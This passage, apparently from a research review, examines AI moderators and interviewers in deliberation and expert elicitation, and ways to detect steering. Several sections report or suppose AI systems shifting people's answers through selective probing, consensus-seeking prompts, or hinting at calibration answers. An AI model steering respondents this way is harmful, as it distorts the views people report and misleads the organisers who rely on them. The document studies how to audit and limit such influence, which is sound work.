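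These transcripts make steering plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Parisi and colleagues planned their sample size to detect changes in agreement, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two strategies make 18 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. But the reported p-value is below 0.001, which remains significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

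The paper doesn't say whether the test counted each person or each group as one observation, so it is unclear whether that p-value is right. Members of a group mostly agree after a discussion, so three answers from one group contain little more information than one. If the test counted people, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.8, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times the reported one. A p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.04, which would not be significant after the correction. The actual p-value may be far below 0.001, so the finding could still hold.

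The two falls are also not independent evidence, since both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If those groups happened to like the Global Fund for Women, both strategies would appear to reduce its share. The analysis compares only final allocations, although the researchers also had the data to compare how much each person's allocation changed during the discussion. That would have removed chance differences in where people started.

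The fall was larger with the principles-based facilitator, which mostly asked questions. If repeating outlying proposals had caused the fall, it should have been larger with the summarising facilitator, whose job was to repeat proposals. The difference is small and may be chance. The problem the principles-based facilitator reported most often was agreement without reasons, so another guess, which the experiment didn't test, is that groups that have to give reasons may favour charities whose work is easy to picture, such as schools for children in remote villages. One participant in a group without a facilitator called the women's fund "too vague".

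Parisi and colleagues also report that, in the first study, Gemini increased an animal charity's share of the money compared with groups that had no facilitator. The first study had no such groups, so the comparison must rely on people from the second. Neither study had human facilitators, who might have steered the money as much or more. A moderator with no stated opinion may well have influenced where real money went, but only a replication can establish how much.

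### The Habermas Machine

The first large experiment with a language model as mediator didn't involve live discussion at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that drafts statements for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. A typical group of five considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, which took about 15 minutes:

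1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. The system drafts several group statements, and members rank them.
3. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
4. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and criticisms, and members rank these too.
5. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The system simulates an election among draft statements before showing any to the group. One language model writes many drafts, and a second predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the winner or the top few.

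The result depends on how accurately the second model predicts each member's preferences. Suppose it predicts that three members prefer statement A to statement B and two prefer B. If it has misread one of the three, a majority actually prefers B, but the group is shown A. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such errors may be more common for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. The model could also misread an expert who writes tersely in a second language.

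To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each six-person group a mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the experiment shows that the system can write better statements than a motivated amateur.

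Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so reading other views wasn't enough. But it seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than whether the mediator was an AI.

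To check whether a system that seeks endorsement would favour the majority, Tessler and colleagues placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale from one side of the issue to the other. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the criticisms. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

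The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%.

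Good deliberation might shift many groups in the same direction, but so would a single slanted mediator. Tessler and colleagues tested for a slant by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further towards one side also moved further that way. They found no significant link, which is reassuring, but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a real effect. A better test would have given some groups in the assembly a different mediator.

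### Objections and later versions

Critics object more to the goal of AI moderation than to the data. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system which optimises for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such technology can take the politics out of political disputes. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

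Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They write that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it fairly describes where the group stands. The preference ratings can't distinguish such a statement from one that avoids the disagreement with vague wording. Zaghouani proposes that every statement should include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and that participants should be able to see which contributions led to each clause and challenge any clause. Nobody has yet tested this design on a group.

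The 2026 follow-up considers much larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting clusters. People could check the statements at each level, whereas nobody could easily tell whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. Tessler and colleagues also worry that statements for very large groups would become bland. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people otherwise have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In an expert panel, these representatives would be simulated experts, and the organisers would no longer be recording what the humans concluded.

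### When experts agree too early

For an expert panel, agreement can be a warning sign. Suppose five experts privately estimate how many days a hospital will need to recover from a cyber attack. Their best estimates are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 48, and each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 6 days. If the organisers average the five distributions, the result has this variance:

variance of the average distribution = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their best estimates

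This gives a variance of 36 + 200 = 236, or a standard deviation of about 15 days. Suppose a moderator writes, "Most of you seem to be around two weeks", and all five settle on 14 days without changing their stated uncertainty. The variance of their best estimates falls to zero and the overall standard deviation falls to 6 days, so the panel looks two and a half times as certain even though nobody has learned anything new about hospitals.

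The outlier is sometimes wrong, as in the starfish example, but the expert who said 48 may be the only one who knows that dozens of hospitals would be waiting for the same supplier. The results from Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a model would be good at getting her to mention this but much worse at getting the others to take it seriously. This is an inference from results for members of the public who had ten minutes to talk. Experts with a whole day and more knowledge of the subject might weigh new information better, or might be more attached to their first estimates.

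The charity experiment shows a more direct risk. Its prompts instructed the models to help groups reach consensus, and its payment scheme rewarded agreement. Consensus isn't a goal of IDEA, so a model with those instructions would work against the procedure. SHELF does end with an agreed distribution, and a summary like "so we're at about 14 days" would have the most influence at that stage. A misrecorded number like Swan's would also matter more there, because the agreed distribution goes straight into the analysis.

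The Habermas Machine suits opinions better than estimates. It holds an election among draft statements to find the one that people are most willing to accept, which is a reasonable aim when a group has to live with a policy. If five experts vote on statements about the hospital, "recovery could take from one week to two months" might win easily, but it would tell the health authority very little. The system also doesn't check facts, so its summary would repeat a mistake that all five had made.

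Parisi and colleagues expect that facilitation might help more where people hold different information or have real conflicts of interest. That describes many expert panels better than three strangers choosing charities. A model could also compare the certainty of the group's final distribution with the spread of the private answers, as O'Hagan recommends human facilitators do. In the hospital example, a fall from 15 days to 6 would be a reason to ask the fifth expert what changed her mind.

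## How to detect and limit steering

An organiser can look for steering before, during and after the interviews. Rehearsals take little effort and catch obvious faults, but only a comparison between people who had different interviewers can show that an interviewer changed anyone's answers.

An AI interviewer needs more testing the more freedom it has. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar et al., 2026) rates the risk as low if the model only switches between text and voice, moderate if it translates or paraphrases, and high if it writes new questions or changes the survey's wording or logic. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned the report, which is the most detailed professional guidance on AI interviewing so far.

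### Before fielding: respondents with known beliefs

A simulated respondent is a language model playing a person. Because the organisers write its beliefs, they can check whether the interview records them accurately. Suppose they write 30 simulated hospital consultants, each with a median estimate of recovery time and a list of reasons, and the AI interviewer questions them. If the medians they wrote average 14 days and the recorded ones average 17, something in the interview is adding three days. The organisers could also write the consultants in pairs, one expecting a fast recovery and one a slow one, and check that the interviewer challenges both equally often.

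*InterviewPlayground* provides an environment for such rehearsals, though it doesn't include this test. Each simulated respondent has 200 short memories, six of them about the interview topic, and set levels of traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose. For each question, a program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a model writes the answer.

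The researchers tested five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated respondents and then with 450 people. Across 12 measures, including the number of leading questions, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. The simulated interviews also exposed a common fault, repetitive questioning. One human participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and simulated respondents made similar complaints.

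A rehearsal with simulated respondents can show which of several interviewers asks more leading questions, but not how far those questions would sway a person, because a simulated respondent is only as suggestible as its instructions make it. *InterviewPlayground* instructs respondents with poor memories to accept details that a question presupposes, while those with good memories correct the interviewer. If an organiser wrote only respondents who resist leading questions, almost any interviewer would pass.

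People also hide some of their reactions. Simulated respondents tended to object openly to uncomfortable questions, which led the interviewer to move on. Human participants more often didn't object during the interview and complained in the survey afterwards.

After a successful rehearsal, Rothschild and colleagues recommend a soft launch, in which the organisers run a few real interviews and read the transcripts before continuing. They also suggest testing awkward inputs, such as typos, slang, strong accents and repeated "don't know" answers.

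### During fielding: random assignment

To measure steering, the organiser randomly assigns respondents to different interviewers and then asks everyone the same closed question in the same words. One group might talk to model A, another to model B, and a third fill in a fixed questionnaire. The difference between two groups' average answers estimates how far one interviewer moves people relative to the other. The platform by Gårdhus and colleagues can do the assignment automatically.

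The groups being compared should differ in only one respect. Austin and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the shift they found on immigration was due to the AI, because no group answered a fixed open question before the closed one. Barari and colleagues came closer to isolating a single behaviour by giving one group only confirmation questions. But in another group they combined requests for more detail with requests for a more relevant answer, partly because they had too few respondents to test each separately.

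A fixed questionnaire is a useful reference point, but its wording can favour one side too. Two models that elicit the same answers may share a slant. An interviewer that makes supporters keener and opponents more hostile can leave the average unchanged, so the organiser should also compare the spread of answers.

Dropout can make the groups' answers differ even when no steering occurred. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, 16% of those who talked to the AI first didn't finish the tariff part, compared with 3% of those who got only closed questions. If the people who quit would have answered one standard deviation lower than those who stayed, losing them would raise the AI group's average by 0.16 standard deviations and the other group's by 0.03. The groups would then differ by 0.13 standard deviations even if the interviewer had changed nobody's mind. Organisers should therefore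 try to get the closed answer from everyone they randomised, including people who abandon the interview.

### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose the organiser wants to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly larger than the shift on immigration. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split opinion, this is a shift of ten percentage points. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (the power).

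With n people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To meet both conditions, the true shift must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

0.2 = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.2² = 392

The organiser needs about 390 people in each group, or 780 in total. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

| What the organiser wants to detect | People per group |
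|---|---|
| A shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| A shift of 0.2 | 390 |
| A shift of 0.2, comparing each of three AI interviewers with a fixed questionnaire | 520 |
| A shift of 0.2 caused by a moderator, in discussion groups of ten | 1,100 |
| A shift of 0.1 | 1,570 |

The third row uses a stricter significance level because making three comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. The fourth assumes a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a discussion group, which makes the design effect 2.8.

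Even if the 780 people show no difference, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, so the organiser can rule out a large shift but not a small one.

Rothschild and colleagues suggest another measure, which treats each configuration of a model as a separate interviewer and calculates the intraclass correlation, as survey researchers do for human interviewers. This would put human and model interviewers on the same scale, but it needs many configurations. Estimates were unstable even with 30 to 40 human interviewers, so researchers studying three models would learn more from comparing them directly.

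### Why ten experts can't reveal the shift

Suppose an organiser randomly assigns ten experts, five to an AI interviewer and five to a human. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63 standard deviations, which is three times the shift the organiser is looking for. The chance of detecting that shift is about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the two averages were identical, the true shift could be as large as 1.5 standard deviations in either direction. A shift would have to be about two standard deviations for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

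Asking each expert more questions helps somewhat. If ten experts each estimate 20 quantities, half with each interviewer in random order, the organiser has 100 answers per interviewer. At best, that would be enough to detect a consistent shift, for instance towards higher values, of about 0.4 standard deviations. But what one interviewer says may affect the answers an expert later gives to the other.

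The organiser could instead test the interviewer on several hundred nurses or students before using it with the panel. That would give a precise estimate of how far the interviewer shifts their answers, but the organiser would have to infer the effect on experts.

### After fielding: transcripts and repeat questions

Random assignment can show that an interviewer changed experts' answers, and the transcripts may show how. An auditor can count leading questions, praise and changes to the agreed definitions, and compare how often the interviewer followed up on reasons for opposing conclusions. If it probed 60% of the reasons for expecting a slow recovery and 30% of the reasons for expecting a fast one, the uneven probing is a plausible source of steering.

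An auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of encountering at least one example of a fault that affects one interview in twenty, but recognising it can be difficult. In *InterviewPlayground*, three people with experience in qualitative research rated excerpts for leading questions and four other features. They agreed only moderately, at 0.62 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model's ratings agreed with the typical human rating about as well, at 0.60 to 0.80.

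A model can therefore screen thousands of transcripts, but Rothschild and colleagues warn against relying on models alone to judge other models, partly because models tend to prefer model-written text. For voice interviews, the auditor should work from the recordings. Tirumala and colleagues note that transcribing the audio again afterwards can fix some errors in the live transcript.

Satisfaction surveys cannot replace an audit. Gheyi and colleagues say their participants' ratings support claims about comfort and acceptability, but not about whether the answers were accurate or complete.

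The organiser can also repeat the closed question a few days later, on a plain form without an interviewer. If the randomised groups still differ, the interview probably had a lasting effect, but if they have converged, it mainly affected what people said at the time. The organiser needs to compare the groups because some people change their answers within days regardless of who interviewed them. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a shift look more durable than it is.

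Follow-ups lose respondents, which makes small shifts harder to detect. If only half of the 390 people in each group reply, the smallest shift the organiser can reliably detect rises from 0.2 to 0.28 standard deviations. Leybzon and colleagues had human interviewers call people back several days after their AI telephone survey. The interviewers spoke to 24 people from the main round and asked what the AI had been like to talk to, but did not repeat the survey questions.

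### Cooke's calibration score

With experts, the organiser can also ask calibration questions and check the answers against the true values. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the intervals in those proportions. Cooke's statistical accuracy score, described in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures how closely they match those proportions.

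Suppose a hospital consultant answers ten calibration questions with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 10.75 |
| Between her 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 | −3.24 |
| Between her 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 3 | −2.43 |
| Above her 95% quantile | 0.5 | 2 | 5.55 |

Half of the true values fell outside her 90% ranges. The statistic combines the four rows:

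statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the actual share in each interval and p is the share she predicted. Each contribution in the table is one term of this sum multiplied by 2N. Her statistic is about 10.6. If her probabilities were right, it would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom and would exceed 10.6 about 1.4% of the time. Her score is therefore 0.014.

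The curve is only approximate for so few questions, and an exact calculation gives about 0.01. Either way, a well-calibrated expert would rarely do this badly by chance. But in 49 studies, most with about ten calibration questions, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05.

### Comparing interviewers by their experts' scores

An organiser could randomly assign experts to an AI or a human interviewer, give them all the same calibration questions, and see which group scores better. This would test the quality of the answers, which comparing average opinions can't do.

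The scores vary too much for a small comparison. Cooke reports that the best and worst experts' scores within one study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so a single expert could decide the result. Counting how often the truth falls inside the experts' ranges gives a steadier measure. If 90% ranges contain the truth 50% of the time with one interviewer and 60% with the other, detecting the difference takes about 384 answers per interviewer, or 39 experts answering ten questions each. The two interviewers together would need about eight panels of ten experts, and probably more, because one expert's answers tend to be wrong in similar ways. Several organisations would have to pool their results.

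The organiser also needs to compare the widths of the ranges. If an interviewer pushed experts into giving ranges that were far too wide, all ten true values might fall inside them, five on each side of the median. The accuracy score would be a respectable 0.55, though the ranges would be useless. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rises as an expert's distribution becomes more concentrated. The information score depends on the other experts' answers, so it can't be compared between studies.

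A language model creates a further problem because its training data may contain the answers to the calibration questions. If it hints at those answers, the experts it interviews will score well. Hinting in the same way on the real question, whose answer nobody knows, would pull the experts towards the model's guess. The organiser should therefore use calibration questions whose answers become known only after the interviews.

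Preferences can't be checked this way because there is no true value to score them against. If two interviewers record average values of 20 and 30 francs for an hour's travel, at least one of them has affected the answers, but scoring can't show which one.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core questions | The model asks different people different things | Less help for confused respondents | With human interviewers, but not as a remedy for AI steering |
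| Private first answers | Later probes, numbers or other people's views change the answer | Early answers may rest on a misunderstanding | Mostly supported by logic |
| Several models | One model's habit affects everyone | Each model needs its own prompts and tests | Not as a safeguard in interviews |
| Frozen versions | An update changes the answers partway through | The model falls behind newer ones | Not directly |
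| Human review | A bad question reaches the respondent | Delay and divided attention | Interviewers' opinions only |
| Right to correct the record | The record misstates what the person said | Time, and people overlook errors | Yes-or-no confirmation, with poor results |
| Published prompts and transcripts | Outsiders can't see how the interviewer behaved | Loss of confidentiality | Not for its effect on steering |

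Fixing the core questions stops the interviewer from changing their wording, but earlier probing can still shift the expert's answers. It is therefore safest to record the answers to all the core questions before any free probing begins.

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, also recommend eliciting each expert's beliefs individually. They report consistent support for some techniques, including avoiding unnecessary anchors, but conflicting evidence on warnings and training. Most other choices of procedure lack such support.

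Dividing respondents among several models reduces the single-interviewer problem described earlier. In that example, one interviewer questioned 1,000 people and the true standard error was 0.145. Three interviewers with independent habits would reduce it to about 0.09. But models from different companies probably share some habits, such as agreeing with the user. If their deviations had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall only to about 0.12.

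*Frozen versions.* Freezing a model keeps its bias constant but doesn't reduce it, so freezing is most useful for surveys that track change over time. Companies can alter or withdraw the models they host, so Gårdhus and colleagues designed their platform for models that researchers can run themselves. Where that isn't possible, Rothschild and colleagues suggest periodically running the same test scenarios through the interviewer to see whether its behaviour has changed.

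*Human review.* A person can approve each question before the respondent sees it. In a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, 17 people with some experience of qualitative research interviewed a researcher who played the interviewee. A second researcher voiced follow-ups written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, some participants worried that the model might say something offensive, and one worried that an interviewer watching a screen would seem not to be listening. The researchers propose simple controls to approve, hold or skip each suggestion, and a log of how the interviewer used them, but they didn't measure whether review reduces steering. Review should catch a blatantly leading question, but probably not selective probing.

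*The right to correct the record.* Respondents can catch errors that no auditor would recognise, especially if the read-back is neutral and invites corrections. Zaghouani's proposal would normally let participants in a deliberation challenge up to three clauses per round, and would let people from underrepresented groups challenge more. An expert panel could adopt a simpler version by emailing each expert their recorded numbers and reasons the next day, when the interviewer is no longer waiting for an answer. This can correct the record, but it won't reveal that the interviewer changed an expert's opinion, because she will approve an accurate account of her new opinion.

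### What organisers have to report

Professional rules now cover part of this. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) require researchers to publish the scripts for interviews conducted by AI, any instructions to chatbots, the tasks AI performed, and how people checked its work. If researchers don't know how the AI was validated, they have to say so. The international code for market research similarly requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

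Rothschild and colleagues explain that a brief mention isn't enough because readers know roughly what to expect from "trained call-center staff", whereas "an AI system" could behave in many unfamiliar ways. Publishing the instructions can help a lot. Readers can trace the interviewer's push for definite opinions to its instructions only because Austin and colleagues printed their whole prompt.

AAPOR's items don't include transcripts or the exact version of the interviewing model, and without these an outsider can't repeat the audit. There are good reasons to withhold some transcripts. *InterviewPlayground* kept its human interviews private because they dealt with sensitive topics, and colleagues could probably identify the members of a ten-person expert panel from their reasoning alone. Organisers could then still publish the model version, the rehearsal results, and each expert's first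 and final numbers without names, and let an independent auditor read the transcripts in confidence.
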